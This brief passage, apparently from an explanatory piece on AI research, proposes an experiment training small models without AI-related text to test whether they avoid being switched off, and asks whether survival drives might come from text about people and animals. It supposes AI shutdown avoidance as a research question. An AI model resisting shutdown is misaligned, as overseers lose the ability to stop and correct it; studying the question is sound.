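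Researchers could also train several small models on text that doesn't discuss AI or shutdown, give them different goals, and test whether they avoid being switched off. If they did, stories about rebellious machines could not be the reason. But the models might still have learned about survival from text about people and animals, which would be very hard to remove without leaving them ignorant of most of the world.
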